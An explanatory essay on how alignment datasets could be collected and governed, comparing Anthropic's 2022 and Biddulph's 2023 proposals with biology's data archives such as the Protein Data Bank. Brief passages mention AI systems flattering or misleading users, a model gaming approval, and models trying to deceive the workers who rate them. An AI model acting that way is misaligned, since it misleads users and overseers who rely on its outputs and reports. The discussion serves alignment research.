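# Centralised and per-researcher collection of alignment datasets: governance, standards and storage

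## What are alignment datasets, and who proposed collecting them centrally?

AI alignment is the effort to make AI systems do what people want without causing harm. Chatbots can fail at this by flattering a user instead of pointing out a mistake, misleading the user, or complying with a forbidden request because it is cleverly worded. Much of the work on these failures uses data. An alignment dataset is any collection of data made to align AI systems, or to help people or AI systems do alignment research.

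A researcher or team can gather such data alone, choosing what to record and keeping the result (per-researcher collection). A central organisation can instead coordinate the work by supplying tools, setting standards and perhaps holding the data in one database. The AI company Anthropic proposed such an organisation in April 2022, and Caleb Biddulph, an engineer, proposed one in January 2023. The two proposals concern different data, so they have less in common than they seem to.

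Alignment uses data at several stages. In the first, called pretraining, a language model learns from an enormous body of text. *Alignment Pretraining* (2026) compares models that differ only in the alignment-related text they learned from, and concludes that writing about AI affects how well aligned the resulting model is. Developers then train the model further on examples and human judgements, and test it on questions written for the purpose. Many proposed solutions to alignment need large amounts of high-quality data from people, which is why the careers organisation 80,000 Hours, in its guide *Data collection for AI alignment*, treats building the pipelines for it as a career in its own right. AI systems now do part of this work too. Anthropic reported in August 2026 that AI agents had proposed training methods and data that significantly reduced ten kinds of alignment failure.

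### Three kinds of data

Preference data consists of people's judgements about which of two or more AI answers is better. Bai, Jones and colleagues (2022), in *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, describe how Anthropic made one of the best-known sets. Crowdworkers held open-ended conversations with a language model and, at each step, picked one of two possible responses. Those on the helpfulness task chose the more helpful and honest response, while those on the "red-teaming" task, who were trying to provoke bad behaviour, chose the more harmful one.

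A single record therefore has three parts: the conversation so far ($x$), the preferred answer ($y_w$) and the other answer ($y_l$). Suppose a worker has asked how to keep bread fresh. Then $x$ is the question, $y_w$ might be a set of usable instructions, and $y_l$ a vague remark about cupboards. The released training set holds 161,000 such conversations, according to *Parameter-Efficient Tuning Helps Language Model Alignment* (2023). From these records developers train a preference model, a second model that gives any answer a score $r$. The usual formula turns two scores into a probability that a person would prefer the first answer:

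$$P(y_w \succ y_l \mid x) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(x,\,y_w) - r(x,\,y_l))}}$$

An answer that scores one point higher than another has a 73% chance of winning the comparison. Training adjusts the scores until they fit the workers' choices, and reinforcement learning then trains the assistant to produce answers that score highly. The record doesn't include the worker's reason, and the choice alone doesn't show which task the worker was doing. Anyone who pooled the raw choices from both tasks without noting the instructions would therefore teach a model that harmful answers are sometimes better.

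A research corpus is a collection of finished papers, posts and transcripts about alignment. Kirchner, Smith and colleagues (2022), in *Understanding AI alignment research*, built the first large one. They gathered 707 papers from the preprint server arXiv, 2,138 posts from the Alignment Forum (a curated discussion site), 1,326 pieces from blogs and personal websites, 582 wiki entries and 494 transcripts of talks and interviews, along with books, reports and newsletter summaries. They mainly wanted to help newcomers find their way around a field that publishes in so many places. Volunteers now maintain a descendant of that collection, the *AI Alignment Research Dataset*, with 14,271 documents. Every record has the same seven basic fields: an identifier, the source, the title, the authors, the full text, a link and the date of publication. The record for Kirchner and colleagues' own paper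 would include its title, five authors, full text and June 2022 date, but nothing about its discarded drafts.

Process data fills that gap. It records how people do research: edit histories, screen recordings, meetings, and logs of work with AI agents. *ScholaWrite* (Le, Wang and colleagues, 2025) is an example from outside alignment. Ten computer science graduate students installed a browser extension that logged their typing in Overleaf, an online editor for scientific papers, over four months. In one record, "author1" on project 1 edits the text "One important expct of studying a LLMs is", changing "expct" to "aspect" and removing the stray "a". Annotators labelled the purpose of this edit "fluency". The record also has a timestamp in milliseconds, which shows that the author was working on the evening of 18 December 2023, United States time.

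The set contains 61,504 such actions from five papers. In four of the five, the extension logged only one of the three or four authors. Writing out sentences accounts for 57% of the actions, while generating and organising ideas together account for 7.5%. A manuscript's edit log starts late in the research process, which makes it less useful for teaching a model where research ideas come from.

Before AI agents could do research, most of the process stayed in researchers' heads, notes and private files, according to *TRACE* (2026). Agents leave much fuller traces because their instructions and intermediate steps already exist as text. Bansal and Balaji (2026), in *OpenDiscoveryTrace*, published 558 complete runs by AI agents on scientific tasks. The three strongest models had similar success rates, between 84% and 89%, but the logs show that one of them made thirty times as many errors as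 another along the way, a difference that a corpus of finished results would have hidden. *Scientist World* (2026) is larger, with about 6,400 hours of recorded AI research. Its average attempt lasts 5.4 hours and includes 25 experiments and nearly four revisions of the original idea. Neither collection is specifically about alignment, but both show what a process record can contain when recording takes almost no effort.

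### Anthropic's proposal

Bai and colleagues mostly let their crowdworkers decide what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. They thought this was good enough for testing a training method, but it did not address how AI systems should behave once the public uses them. They wrote that researchers alone should not decide this. Outsiders had little chance to contribute because nobody had settled what form useful data should take. By 2022, several laboratories were using similar methods to teach models human preferences, and ranked comparisons between answers seemed to work better than many alternatives as models grew. An institution without machine-learning expertise could now, in principle, produce data that developers could use.

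In a section headed "Alignment Data as a Public Good", Bai and colleagues suggested that an independent organisation with ethical, legal and cultural expertise could create a very high-quality dataset of comparisons expressing how people want AI to behave. A "novel governance structure" would let a wider range of people influence how the organisation made and curated the data. They contrasted this with existing practice, in which private companies made such decisions opaquely and under structures that gave power to people with a financial stake. This criticism also applied to Anthropic, itself a private company. Developers could use the dataset to test models as well as to train them, and it might begin to establish standards of behaviour. Bai and colleagues called the idea "just one speculative possibility", and they named no funder, legal form or method for choosing who would have a say.

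In the same section, Bai and colleagues also made a proposal that requires no new organisation. They wanted developers to keep alignment data apart from commercial data and share it openly as a "safety commons" for the research community. Knowledge about alignment sat inside separate organisations, and sharing data looked like the easiest way to let others check results. They saw no potential for harm in releasing it. A company that builds its alignment data from conversations with users can cite users' privacy as a reason to publish nothing.

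Sterner, Gilbert and Franz (2020), in *Decentralized but Globally Coordinated Biodiversity Data*, use "commons" in its technical sense, to mean the way a community manages a shared resource rather than the resource itself. By that definition, a dataset that anyone can download is not yet a commons, because somebody still has to decide who may add to it, alter it or remove things from it.

Anthropic later released its comparisons, and in April 2023 a crowd-sourcing project published *OpenAssistant Conversations* with the stated aim of democratising alignment research. These releases met the call for sharing better than the call for an institution in which society has a voice. There is also some evidence that the worry behind the second call was sound. *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, an audit of Anthropic's released data, found quality problems and gaps in coverage, and experiments with the dataset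 produced models whose safety behaviour differed across demographic groups. An independent organisation might have caught these faults, though the audit does not show whether it would have.

### Biddulph's proposal

Caleb Biddulph, then an engineer at Google writing in a personal capacity, urged alignment researchers to record the intermediate stages of their work so that someone could later train AI research assistants on the records. A ten-page paper can take years of thought, and a model trained only on the paper gets little help in learning the steps behind it. He pointed to the finding that language models solve problems better when prompted to reason step by step. The assistants he imagined ranged from writing aids and sounding boards for newcomers without a mentor to systems that carry out alignment research on their own.

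He also thought a model that learns to do what a researcher would do next was less likely to deceive people than one that learns to maximise the researcher's approval, since a model can gain approval by gaming it. The drawback was that imitation would probably limit the model to human ability or below, though speed and large numbers of copies might partly make up for this. As far as he knew, nobody in alignment or any other science was then recording their own research for this purpose. He added that alignment might gain an advantage over other AI research if its researchers did so first.

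His list of sources begins with existing posts and papers. These were easy to collect, and Kirchner and colleagues had done so, but they show little of the research process. He ranked code histories fairly low, because he expected the crucial insights to lie in what researchers write to each other, and because coding models would improve anyway. He was more interested in document histories. Google Docs records edits, so a model could try to predict the author's next insertion or deletion in a half-finished draft. Reviewers' comments would give it practice in responding to criticism. Researchers could contribute old documents as well as new ones, and a bot could log the history of any document they shared with it. Collecting Slack messages and email would also require no change in working habits.

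Other sources require more from people. Screen and keystroke recordings would capture work in browsers, code editors and planning tools, which document histories miss. As a precedent, Biddulph cited an OpenAI model that had learned to play Minecraft from YouTube videos. Meetings contain a lot of reasoning in a short time, but everyone in the room has to agree to the recording. The most demanding source was running commentary, in which researchers explain their work as they do it. Neel Nanda, a researcher who studies the inner workings of neural networks, had recently filmed himself doing this on a small problem. He guessed that narrating his own normal work would make it take 10–20% longer, not counting the longer job of preparing a polished tutorial. Biddulph thought most researchers should narrate only occasionally, if at all. But he generally preferred to save too much, since people can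 reduce video to text later but can't recover what they have deleted.

He discussed organisation only at the end. In his view, any researcher could start recording at once. If the community took up the idea, the next step would be to coordinate the work under a single organisation that would provide dedicated tools, set standards and best practices, and "possibly" store some of the data in a central database. He had reason not to commit to a central database, because he had already suggested, when discussing privacy and security, that contributors might store their own recordings and decide when, and on what conditions, to release them.

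The two proposals use the phrase "alignment data" for different things. Bai and colleagues mean judgements that almost anybody can give, and they worry about whose judgements count, because even an enormous preference dataset can represent the wrong people. Biddulph means a by-product of work that few people do, and he worries about whether enough of it will exist when models are able to learn from it. In April 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in *Can we safely automate alignment research?*, still counted data scarcity among the ways the automation of alignment research could fail, because the field is young and has few examples of good work and few experts to give feedback. An organisation that addresses Bai and colleagues' concern needs legitimacy, while one that addresses Biddulph's mainly needs to make recording easy and safe enough that busy researchers will do it.

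### What can be central

"Centralised collection" covers four functions that can be handled separately. Tools are the software that captures and submits records, like the browser extension that Le and colleagues built. Standards fix the format of a record and its metadata, which describes who made the record, when, how and with what consent. Curation is deciding which contributions enter a collection, then checking, cleaning, labelling and removing them. Storage covers where the data is kept and who operates the machines.

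Kirchner and colleagues' corpus took a lot of judgement to curate. They started from an existing bibliography, added papers by hand, and trained a classifier to find papers they had missed. Given one alignment paper and one paper that alignment researchers had merely cited, the classifier ranked the alignment paper higher about 75% of the time. They added new papers that scored above a cutoff they had chosen partly by inspection. One small team therefore decided what counts as alignment research for everyone who uses the corpus, although anyone can keep a copy.

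Biologists have separated these functions for years. *Data Lakes, Clouds, and Commons*, a review of platforms for genomic data, lists governance agreements, the data model, submission and curation as distinct steps in building a shared resource. *Decentralized databases in biomedical research* notes that several institutions divide the curation of UniProt, a protein database. In biodiversity research, museums and survey projects keep their own collections but describe their observations in a common format, Darwin Core, so a global portal can serve more than 1.5 billion records.

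In *A decentralized future for the open-science databases*, Sharma, Munteanu and colleagues (2025) draw the main structural distinction, between centralised and federated architectures. In a centralised architecture, one institution holds both the repository and the decision-making power. In a federated one, independent sites keep control of their data and connect through shared metadata, policies and security rules. Their chief example is ELIXIR, a European life-sciences network with a central registry and sites spread across some 240 research institutes. These cases show that storage and decision-making can be split at large scale. They are weaker evidence on whether alignment researchers would take part, since a gene sequence is far easier to share than a recording of a private meeting.

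Four main arrangements follow from the ways of dividing the work.

| Arrangement | Tools | Standards | Curation | Storage | Example |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All per-researcher | Each chooses | Each chooses | Each researcher | Each researcher | A researcher who records their own screen |
| Shared standards only | Each chooses | Common | Local | Local | Museums that adopt Darwin Core |
| Shared catalogue, local storage ("federated storage") | Common search, local capture | Common, at least for metadata | Mostly local | Local | ELIXIR |
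| Central store | Usually common | Common | Usually central, sometimes divided | One operator | *AI Alignment Research Dataset* |

Biddulph's organisation could take any of the last three forms, provided it also supplied the recording tools. Bai and colleagues' organisation has less freedom because it would have to control curation. They wanted to move decisions about what goes into the dataset out of private companies. Storage would hardly matter, since anyone could host a copy of the openly published dataset.

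## What could one organisation do better than researchers acting alone?

A researcher can start recording without anyone's help, so a central organisation is worth having only if it adds something. It could pay the set-up costs once for everybody, get contributors to use a common form so that other people can combine their records, make data easy to find and reuse, and keep data after a project ends or a researcher changes jobs. An organisation could succeed at one of these and fail at the others. The argument about set-up costs is mostly arithmetic. There is a good deal of evidence on the other three from biology, medicine and psychology, but very little from alignment.

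### Paying for set-up once

A researcher who wants usable records of their work has to decide what to capture, install and test the software, get colleagues' consent, arrange backups, and find a way to remove passwords and private messages. Researchers who work alone each repeat all of this. An organisation could do most of it once, as Le and colleagues did when they wrote one browser extension for all ten of their students.

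Suppose that setting up alone takes a researcher $F$ hours, setting up with shared tools takes $f$ hours, and building the tools costs the organisation $G$ hours. With $N$ participants, the organisation saves more time than it uses when

$$N(F - f) > G$$

As a hypothetical example, let $F$ be 40 hours, $f$ 4 hours and $G$ 3,600 hours, roughly what two people work in a year. Each participant saves 36 hours, so the organisation breaks even at 3,600 / 36 = 100 participants. If only a fifth of eligible researchers take part, it needs 500 eligible researchers to break even.

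The field is just about large enough for one organisation to save researchers more time than it spends. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* (2025) puts technical AI safety research at 604 full-time equivalents in 67 organisations, growing by 21% a year. A fifth of that is about 121 people, who would together save about 4,350 hours, 750 more than the organisation spent. The count is rough because it relies on an intuitive guess for each organisation, made after looking at team pages, LinkedIn profiles and published work. One reader noticed that the figures for past years kept being revised upwards, and suggested that the current figure was probably 50–100% too low.

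The total also depends on who is counted. Arb Research's *Shallow review of technical AI safety, 2025* (2025) estimates that more than 500 full-time equivalents, "in some sense", work on "iterative alignment" alone, mostly in the teams that adjust companies' models after pretraining. But company staff are probably the least free to hand over recordings of their work. Excluding the 90 people the first count places at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Meta reduces the total from 604 to 514. One-fifth take-up would then give 103 people, barely above break-even. The one-fifth figure is a guess, and direct evidence on demand comes from interviews with alignment researchers in 2022.

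Changing one assumption at a time can move the result a long way:

| Illustrative assumption | Participants needed to break even | Share of 604 |
|---|---|---|
| Original numbers | 100 | 17% |
| Shared tools take 12 hours to set up, not 4 | 129 | 21% |
| The organisation also employs one maintainer (1,800 hours a year) for five years | 350 | 58% |
| Setting up alone takes 10 hours, not 40 | 600 | 99% |

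A researcher working alone can quickly set up collection from simple sources such as Google Docs histories and video calls, so shared tools would save little there. They would save much more on keystroke logs, or on screen recordings that need cleaning before anyone else can see them. If AI coding agents halve $F$, $f$ and $G$ together, break-even stays at 100.

The formula includes only the hours spent on setting up and building. It leaves out the value of what other people can do with the data, which is the main reason to collect any and could justify the organisation even if it saved no time. It also leaves out management, user support and delay. Researchers who wait for a committee to settle on a standard record nothing in the meantime, and they can't go back and record the meetings they missed.

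### Records that fit together

Suppose 20 researchers each keep records in their own format, and 10 teams want to train models on all the records. If every team writes its own converters, they need 200 in total. With a common format, each researcher needs one converter to export and each team needs one to import, for a total of 30. These numbers are also illustrative, and the gap would be smaller if the teams shared their converters.

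Agreeing on a file format is easier than making sure others can understand the data, because the person who could explain it has usually moved on to other work. *Willingness to Share Research Data* examines the responses to an earlier request for data from 49 psychology papers. Authors had shared some data for 21 of the papers. For another 12, they had promised to send data later but still hadn't six years on, commonly because the data weren't ready or because they first had to write a codebook, the document that explains what each variable means. Nobody had reminded them, and a reminder might have produced a few more datasets.

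Process data would be harder still to interpret. A log might show that a researcher deleted three paragraphs late at night, but not that a colleague had just found a bug in the experiment. Under a shared standard, contributors could add a line of explanation while they still remembered the reason. Somebody would have to write the standard and persuade people to follow it, but museums that use Darwin Core have shown that a shared standard doesn't need a central database.

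### Data that other people can find

Scientists who keep their own data often promise to share it on request. To test that promise, Gabelica, Bojčić and Puljak, in *Many researchers were not compliant with their published data sharing statement*, examined 3,556 articles published in January 2019 in 333 open-access journals from the publisher BioMed Central. These journals require authors to state whether their data are available, and the most common statement, at 42%, offered the data on reasonable request. Gabelica and colleagues then requested data from the 1,792 papers whose authors had offered to share it. Only 254 authors replied (14%), and 122 supplied the data (6.8%).

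Of the authors who didn't share their data, 1,538 never answered and 132 answered but sent nothing. The Publication Plan's *The reality of data sharing behaviour* (2022) lists barriers including missing consent or ethical approval, a move to another project or institution, and misplaced data. A central body could prevent much of the non-response by making it somebody's job to answer requests. It could also ask for consent to sharing when it collects the data, which is much easier than tracking people down afterwards. It couldn't release old recordings of people who had never agreed to sharing.

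Other attempts to obtain data on request have had more success, though it was still limited. *Handling Open Research Data within the Max Planck Society* (2024) reports that requesters obtained data for about 20% of 84 papers from 2020 whose authors had offered it on request. *Data sharing practices and data availability upon request differ across scientific disciplines* reports an average of 39.4% for papers in *Nature* and *Science*, ranging from 27.9% to 56.1% by field. Authors refused more often when the data were complex, and social scientists and psychologists refused more often than natural scientists. Recordings of researchers at work are complex data about people, so requests for them would probably succeed less often than average.

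All these requests were for data behind published papers, so the people asking knew that the data existed. Outsiders have no way of knowing that a researcher has six months of screen recordings on a hard drive. A catalogue could describe such recordings and the conditions for using them while the files stayed where they were. It might therefore help even more with process data than with ordinary research data.

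### Data that outlasts a job

Vines, Albert and colleagues (2013), in *The availability of research data declines rapidly with article age*, measured how quickly data disappear when authors look after them. They studied only body measurements of plants and animals, because biologists have collected these in much the same way for decades. In April 2013 they emailed requests for the data behind 516 papers published between 1991 and 2011, and sent one reminder. They received 101 datasets (19%). For another 20 papers, the authors still had the data but wouldn't share them, and for 37 the authors had lost the data or could no longer read the disks.

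Among authors who reported what had happened to their data, the odds that the data still existed fell by 17% for each year of the paper's age. Odds are the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't. If the data initially have a 90% chance of existing, the odds are 9 to 1. Ten years later, the odds are $9 \times 0.83^{10} \approx 1.4$ to 1, a chance of about 58%.

Once Vines and colleagues had found an email address that seemed to work, they got a reply about 50% of the time, regardless of the paper's age. The main problem with older papers was that the data were lost or inaccessible. Some were on a stolen computer, others were possibly in a parent's attic, and others were on floppy or Zip disks that the owner no longer had a drive to read. The odds of finding a working address also fell by 7% for each year of a paper's age.

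The figures for single years are shaky. The 33% survival rate for 1991, for example, comes from six informative replies. Vines and colleagues also acknowledge that they wanted the data for a reproducibility study, which gave authors little reason to spend days recovering old files. Floppy disks are also no longer the problem. However, *Estimating the reproducibility of social learning research published between 1955 and 2018* reports a similar decline in a different field, with the chance of recovering a paper's data halving every 5.7 years.

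If alignment data disappeared at that rate, more than a fifth would be gone within two years. Alignment groups can also be short-lived. *AI Safety Field Growth Analysis 2025* lists three technical groups as closed in 2024, including the Future of Humanity Institute and New York University's Alignment Research Group.

Data that authors put online lasts better than data they keep themselves. *Long-term availability of data associated with articles in PLOS ONE* covers papers from 2014 to 2016, and more than 80% of the data resources they linked to were still available years later. Permanent identifiers held up better than ordinary web links. The comparison with Vines and colleagues isn't fair, because these papers were younger and their authors had already chosen to publish the data. But Vines and colleagues also recommended depositing data in a public archive at publication, before the author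 can lose it.

Alignment researchers don't need their own organisation to store data, because they can use general repositories. Vines and colleagues, for example, put their data in Dryad. This would work well for a research corpus or a preference dataset, but less well for recordings of private meetings, because somebody has to decide, perhaps years later, who may see them.

### The Protein Data Bank

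One central organisation, the Protein Data Bank, has achieved all four aims in its field. It is the single worldwide archive of the three-dimensional structures of proteins and related molecules. *The data universe of structural biology* (Berman, Vallat and Lawson, 2020) traces its history from 1971, when Berman helped to set it up with seven structures. Scientists had seen even in the 1960s that such data could help them predict a protein's structure, so they were collecting partly for a use that didn't exist yet, as Biddulph wants alignment researchers to do.

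Deposit was voluntary, and Tom Koetzle, who ran the archive from 1973, wrote to crystallographers to tell them about it. In the 1980s some of them began to campaign for a rule requiring deposit. Almost 200 signed a petition, and in 1989 the International Union of Crystallography recommended that authors deposit their atomic coordinates, with an optional delay before release. Journals gradually made deposit a condition of publication, and virtually all that publish such structures now require it. Rules like this don't always work. Times Higher Education's *Tackle ‘weak’ enforcement of data sharing rules, journals told* describes a paper in *PLOS Medicine* which argues that compliance with data-sharing policies is low and enforcement weak at most journals. Crystallographers had the advantage of one recognised archive and strong support for the rule among themselves.

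Changing the common format took even longer. The original imitated an 80-column punched card, which limited the number of atoms in a file, so large structures had to be split across several. A better format was ready by 1997, but crystallographers resisted it because they could read the old format by eye and hundreds of programs relied on the old format. Software developers agreed to switch only in 2011, and the new format became compulsory for X-ray structures in 2019. Staff also had to repair inconsistent formats and incomplete metadata in the older records before anyone could analyse them systematically, according to *Ten rules for a structural bioinformatic analysis*. Feng, Balasubramaniyan and colleagues (2026), in *Protein Data Bank (PDB) Archive*, expect the four-character identifiers, which also date from the punched-card format, to run out by 2028, and are asking journals, software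 developers and other databases to prepare for twelve-character ones.

*Worldwide Protein Data Bank biocuration supporting open access* describes how expert curators check every deposit for consistency and scientific accuracy, convert its terms to a standard vocabulary and link it to other databases. These checks had a serious gap for decades, because depositors of X-ray structures didn't have to include the underlying experimental measurements until 2008. Amid suspicions that a few structures were fraudulent, a group of experts then ran all 70,000 or so structures through a set of tests, and their recommendations became the basis of a standard validation report. Many journals now ask authors to submit that report with their manuscript.

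Running a central archive takes a lot of labour. *RCSB PDB AI Help Desk* (Chithari, Young and colleagues, 2026) reports that the Protein Data Bank received more than 20,000 deposits in 2025 and has about 20 curators worldwide. The American centre alone received about 19,000 messages from depositors that year, while its federal funding lagged behind inflation. Answering the messages takes so much time that the staff have built an AI help desk. A small alignment organisation would receive far fewer records, but its contributors would have questions too, and the break-even formula leaves out the hours spent answering them.

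The archive's most famous use came almost fifty years after it opened. *Highly accurate protein structure prediction with AlphaFold* (Jumper, Evans and colleagues, 2021) describes how DeepMind trained AlphaFold on the archive's structures released by 30 April 2018. In a 2020 contest to predict newly solved structures that had not yet been published, AlphaFold's median error was 0.96 ångströms, less than the width of a carbon atom, compared with 2.8 ångströms for the next best method.

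Data from the Protein Data Bank were enough to train AlphaFold to high accuracy. To improve it further, Jumper and colleagues had a trained version predict about 350,000 more structures, kept the most confident predictions, and trained a new version on a mixture of these and the real structures. AlphaFold also draws on large databases of protein sequences, and its accuracy fell noticeably when the team removed two of them. So the archive wasn't sufficient for AlphaFold's full accuracy, but it was very probably necessary. Liang and Zardecki (2025), in *RCSB Protein Data Bank (PDB)*, write that the protein research behind the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry "depended critically" on open access to the archive's structures. They work for the archive, but Jumper and colleagues also credit the "large and well-curated" databases that experimenters had assembled. Few researchers could have produced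 a substitute, since repeating the experiments would cost about $19 billion, according to an estimate cited in *PDBe and PDBe‐KB*.

### How far the comparison carries over

The Protein Data Bank shows that a shared collection can be worth building decades before anyone knows how to use it fully. It is much less certain that alignment researchers could do the same with process data, because protein structures are unusually easy to share.

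An alignment organisation couldn't rely on required deposit, which the Protein Data Bank has had for decades. Atomic coordinates reveal nothing about anybody's private life, and crystallographers mainly risked losing a head start on their rivals, much of which the delay before release preserved. A recording of a meeting contains the voices of everyone present, their unpublished ideas and perhaps their opinions of a colleague, so a journal couldn't reasonably refuse a paper because its authors wouldn't share such recordings. A good deal of alignment research also appears on forums and blogs rather than in journals.

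Crystallographers also agreed on what they were describing, which was the atoms in a molecule and their positions, but still needed more than twenty years to replace one file format. Alignment researchers have no comparable agreement on the basic unit of a research process, which might be a keystroke, an experiment or a change of mind. Le and colleagues' records of typing and Bansal and Balaji's records of AI agents have little in common except that both are in chronological order. An organisation that fixed a detailed standard now could easily choose the wrong unit and be stuck with it. It would do better to start with a few fields that every record needs, such as date, author, source and consent.

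Checking process data is harder still. Curators can compare a protein structure with the measurements behind it and find mistakes that an honest depositor missed. With process data, they can confirm that a recording is complete and that its timestamps make sense, but not that a researcher's running commentary gives the real reasons for a decision, or that the decision was a good one. AlphaFold's developers could also test each prediction against a structure determined by experiment, whereas much of alignment research has no verified answers to test against.

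Other alignment datasets are more like protein structures. The documents in a research corpus are already public. Preference data has a simple format, and crowdworkers can agree to publication before they begin. Unlike with protein structures, however, no experiment can determine which answer people ought to prefer.

Structural biology has something like process data. Since 2012, scientists who use electron microscopes have been able to deposit their raw images and intermediate files in an archive separate from the main one, which holds their finished maps. These files contain no personal information, and other scientists can use them to improve their software. Berman and colleagues report that by 2020, about 4% of the maps deposited since the archive opened had such files.

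## Did researchers want such an organisation when someone tried to found one?

The break-even formula assumes that shared tools save time, but they do so only if researchers want to use them. The most direct evidence on demand comes from the summer of 2022, when two recent graduates tried to found a company that would make datasets to order for alignment researchers. They interviewed about 15 possible customers and dropped the plan after roughly a month. They describe what they heard and why they stopped in *Why we're not founding a human-data-for-alignment org* (L Rudolf L and Putz, 2022).

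### The case for a specialist supplier

Other people had already asked for such a company. 80,000 Hours relayed a suggestion from the alignment researcher Beth Barnes that somebody start one. The Future Fund, the philanthropic fund of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, chose the idea as a winner in a competition and added it to its public list of projects. The winning entry described a startup that would put quality ahead of cost, follow complicated instructions and return data quickly. Its workers might judge whether a critique of an argument was good, or break a hard question into easier ones. Some research teams were hiring and managing their own contractors because existing services didn't fully meet their needs.

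The two graduates had further reasons to think a specialist could do better than general suppliers, which might neglect a niche as small as alignment. A supplier that understood the research could make many small decisions without asking its customers. It might also pay for precautions that they wouldn't, such as checking whether a model was trying to deceive the workers who rated its answers.

They considered a non-profit that would offer its services free or at a discount, but preferred a company because a company soon finds out if nobody wants its product. A non-profit in that position can carry on for years in what they called an "undead state". A central archive that relied on grants and gave its data away would face the same danger.

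### What the researchers said

People are often polite about a stranger's idea, so the pair followed *The Mom Test*, a book about interviewing customers. It recommends questions so factual that even your mother couldn't mislead you with encouragement. For example, "How long did your last dataset take?" is less likely to draw a polite answer than "Would you use a service for alignment data?" Each interview was meant to start with the researcher's biggest problems, before anyone mentioned human data. The pair then asked about past datasets, how long they took, and anything that suppliers such as Surge AI, Scale AI and Upwork had failed to do.

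They had picked most of the interviewees because those researchers needed human data for their work. Demand should therefore have looked stronger in the interviews than in the field as a whole, which makes a lukewarm response stronger evidence of weak demand.

The researchers did find data collection slow and laborious. OpenAI's WebGPT project, for example, trained a language model to answer long questions by searching the web. Workers showed the model how to find answers and compared pairs of answers it had written. One person from OpenAI estimated that collecting data took about 60% of the team's effort, and that adjusting for people's skill hardly changed this share. Ought, a small AI research organisation, spent about 15 hours a week gathering data and would have been happy to hand this work over.

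The most enthusiastic interviewee had recently spent a month writing test examples, screening workers and adjusting instructions, and thought an outside organisation could have made this much quicker, perhaps reducing it to a single day. This researcher's team would have paid about three times its current rate for much better data, and had passed over many projects because it couldn't get good enough judgements. But the researcher had not yet worked with Surge, and the team faced some obstacles that no supplier could remove. For instance, it wanted feedback on the quality of code, but software engineers' time cost too much. Several other researchers expressed vaguely similar wishes, but less strongly.

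No lab described human data as a key bottleneck that it would go to great lengths to fix. When the pair asked what was holding alignment research back, many researchers named a shortage of skilled people, especially people who know machine learning. Most of those who had used Surge were fairly satisfied with it. Redwood Research, an alignment organisation, had hired Surge's workers to find prompts that made a model write about someone getting injured. Redwood's staff found the process somewhat painful, but mostly because working with people is slower and messier than working with code.

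OpenAI's staff had more complaints. They had used Surge mainly to find workers, and had built the interfaces and managed the project themselves. They struggled to get highly competent workers for steady hours, and a small fraction of the workers often produced most of the data. They wished that somebody at Surge had understood the project better. A specialist could have done better, though someone at Redwood warned that beating Surge was "not an easy task".

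The largest labs could also do the work themselves. Anthropic was hiring a data team, DeepMind had access to Google's crowdworkers, and OpenAI had at least one specialist and was advertising for more. Smaller groups would still need outside suppliers, but the pair thought these groups mattered less because they didn't have the best models. Even in a 90th-percentile outcome, the pair expected the company to have only about ten people after five years.

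In the comments on *Why we're not founding a human-data-for-alignment org*, the Future Fund said it had taken the idea off its list. Someone from Surge replied that the company was motivated by alignment and already helped customers write instructions, build interfaces and check quality.

### Why data collection is hard to hand over

Even a better supplier than Surge would have had to deal with repeated changes to the instructions. Researchers told the pair that they usually look at the first batch, discover that the workers have understood the task differently, and change the instructions, often several times.

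Suppose workers on a project like Redwood's have to mark every passage in which somebody gets injured. The first batch might include a character who faints, a soldier whose old wound aches and a punch that misses. Someone has to decide whether each counts, and every decision changes what the model will learn to avoid. A supplier that decides alone is making choices about the research, but asking the researcher each time saves much less work. One researcher at OpenAI found that it often took more effort to explain an idea reliably than to do the task. L Rudolf L and Putz therefore doubted that an outside supplier could do this as well as a new member of the research team.

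So the WebGPT team couldn't have outsourced the whole 60%. If half of that effort went on studying answers and revising instructions, for example, a supplier could have taken over at most 30% of the team's work. The estimate that a month could shrink to a day has a similar weakness. A supplier can screen workers in advance, but part of that month went on adjusting the instructions.

The objection is strongest for new data made for a particular experiment. It is weak against a shared archive, because researchers have already made these decisions by the time they deposit a finished dataset. Saving a paper's edit history doesn't require an outsider to make any decisions either.

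A practitioner who worked on such datasets at OpenAI also thought researchers should begin by doing the work themselves. They were replying to *Idea*, a proposal for an alignment dataset aimed at very capable models. *Idea* argued that a model could learn nothing from existing data about judging the plans of a superhuman AI. The practitioner recommended building tiny versions first, then switching early to paid workers and expecting to correct them repeatedly. They added that models could generate more examples from the first few, and that a classifier that picks out suitable examples was sometimes as good as more data. They thought it best to collect data that researchers wanted to use right away, "not for some nebulous possible future research".

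That last piece of advice seems to conflict with the history of the Protein Data Bank, whose most famous use came decades after it opened. But the archive only had to pay for checking and keeping structures that crystallographers had determined for their own research. Paying people to make data from scratch for an uncertain future use is much riskier. Biddulph's plan carries little of this risk when researchers save document histories that already exist, and more when they spend extra time narrating their work.

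### The Visible Thoughts bounty

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that works on AI risk, took this kind of gamble in November 2021, when it offered up to $1.2 million for a collection of text adventures (MIRI, 2021). In these, a "dungeon master" describes a scene and a player types what to do next. Writers also had to record the dungeon master's thoughts at every step. In one example, the player hears a shout at a magical academy. According to the dungeon master's thoughts, a fire mage called Morven is shouting after finding a zombie, and the player's roommate recognises the voice but doesn't know about the zombie. The roommate therefore worries aloud that Morven will set the academy on fire.

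MIRI hoped that a model trained on such stories would write out its thoughts before each new passage, so that people could follow how it planned the story and change the story by changing the thoughts. A full adventure would have about 1,000 steps and 300,000 words, mostly thoughts, and would take a skilled author around two months. MIRI offered $20,000 for each of the first ten adventures and $1 million for a further 100. It guessed that an adequate dataset would take about 20 years of authors' time.

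MIRI had a training experiment in mind, but thought that GPT-3, then one of the strongest language models, might not be able to use the data, in which case a later model might. The two graduates considered the bounty as a first project and turned it down. They found the plans for using the dataset vague, and doubted that many people would spend three months writing one such story. They also didn't want to depend on one person, MIRI's Eliezer Yudkowsky, to decide whether the work was good enough.

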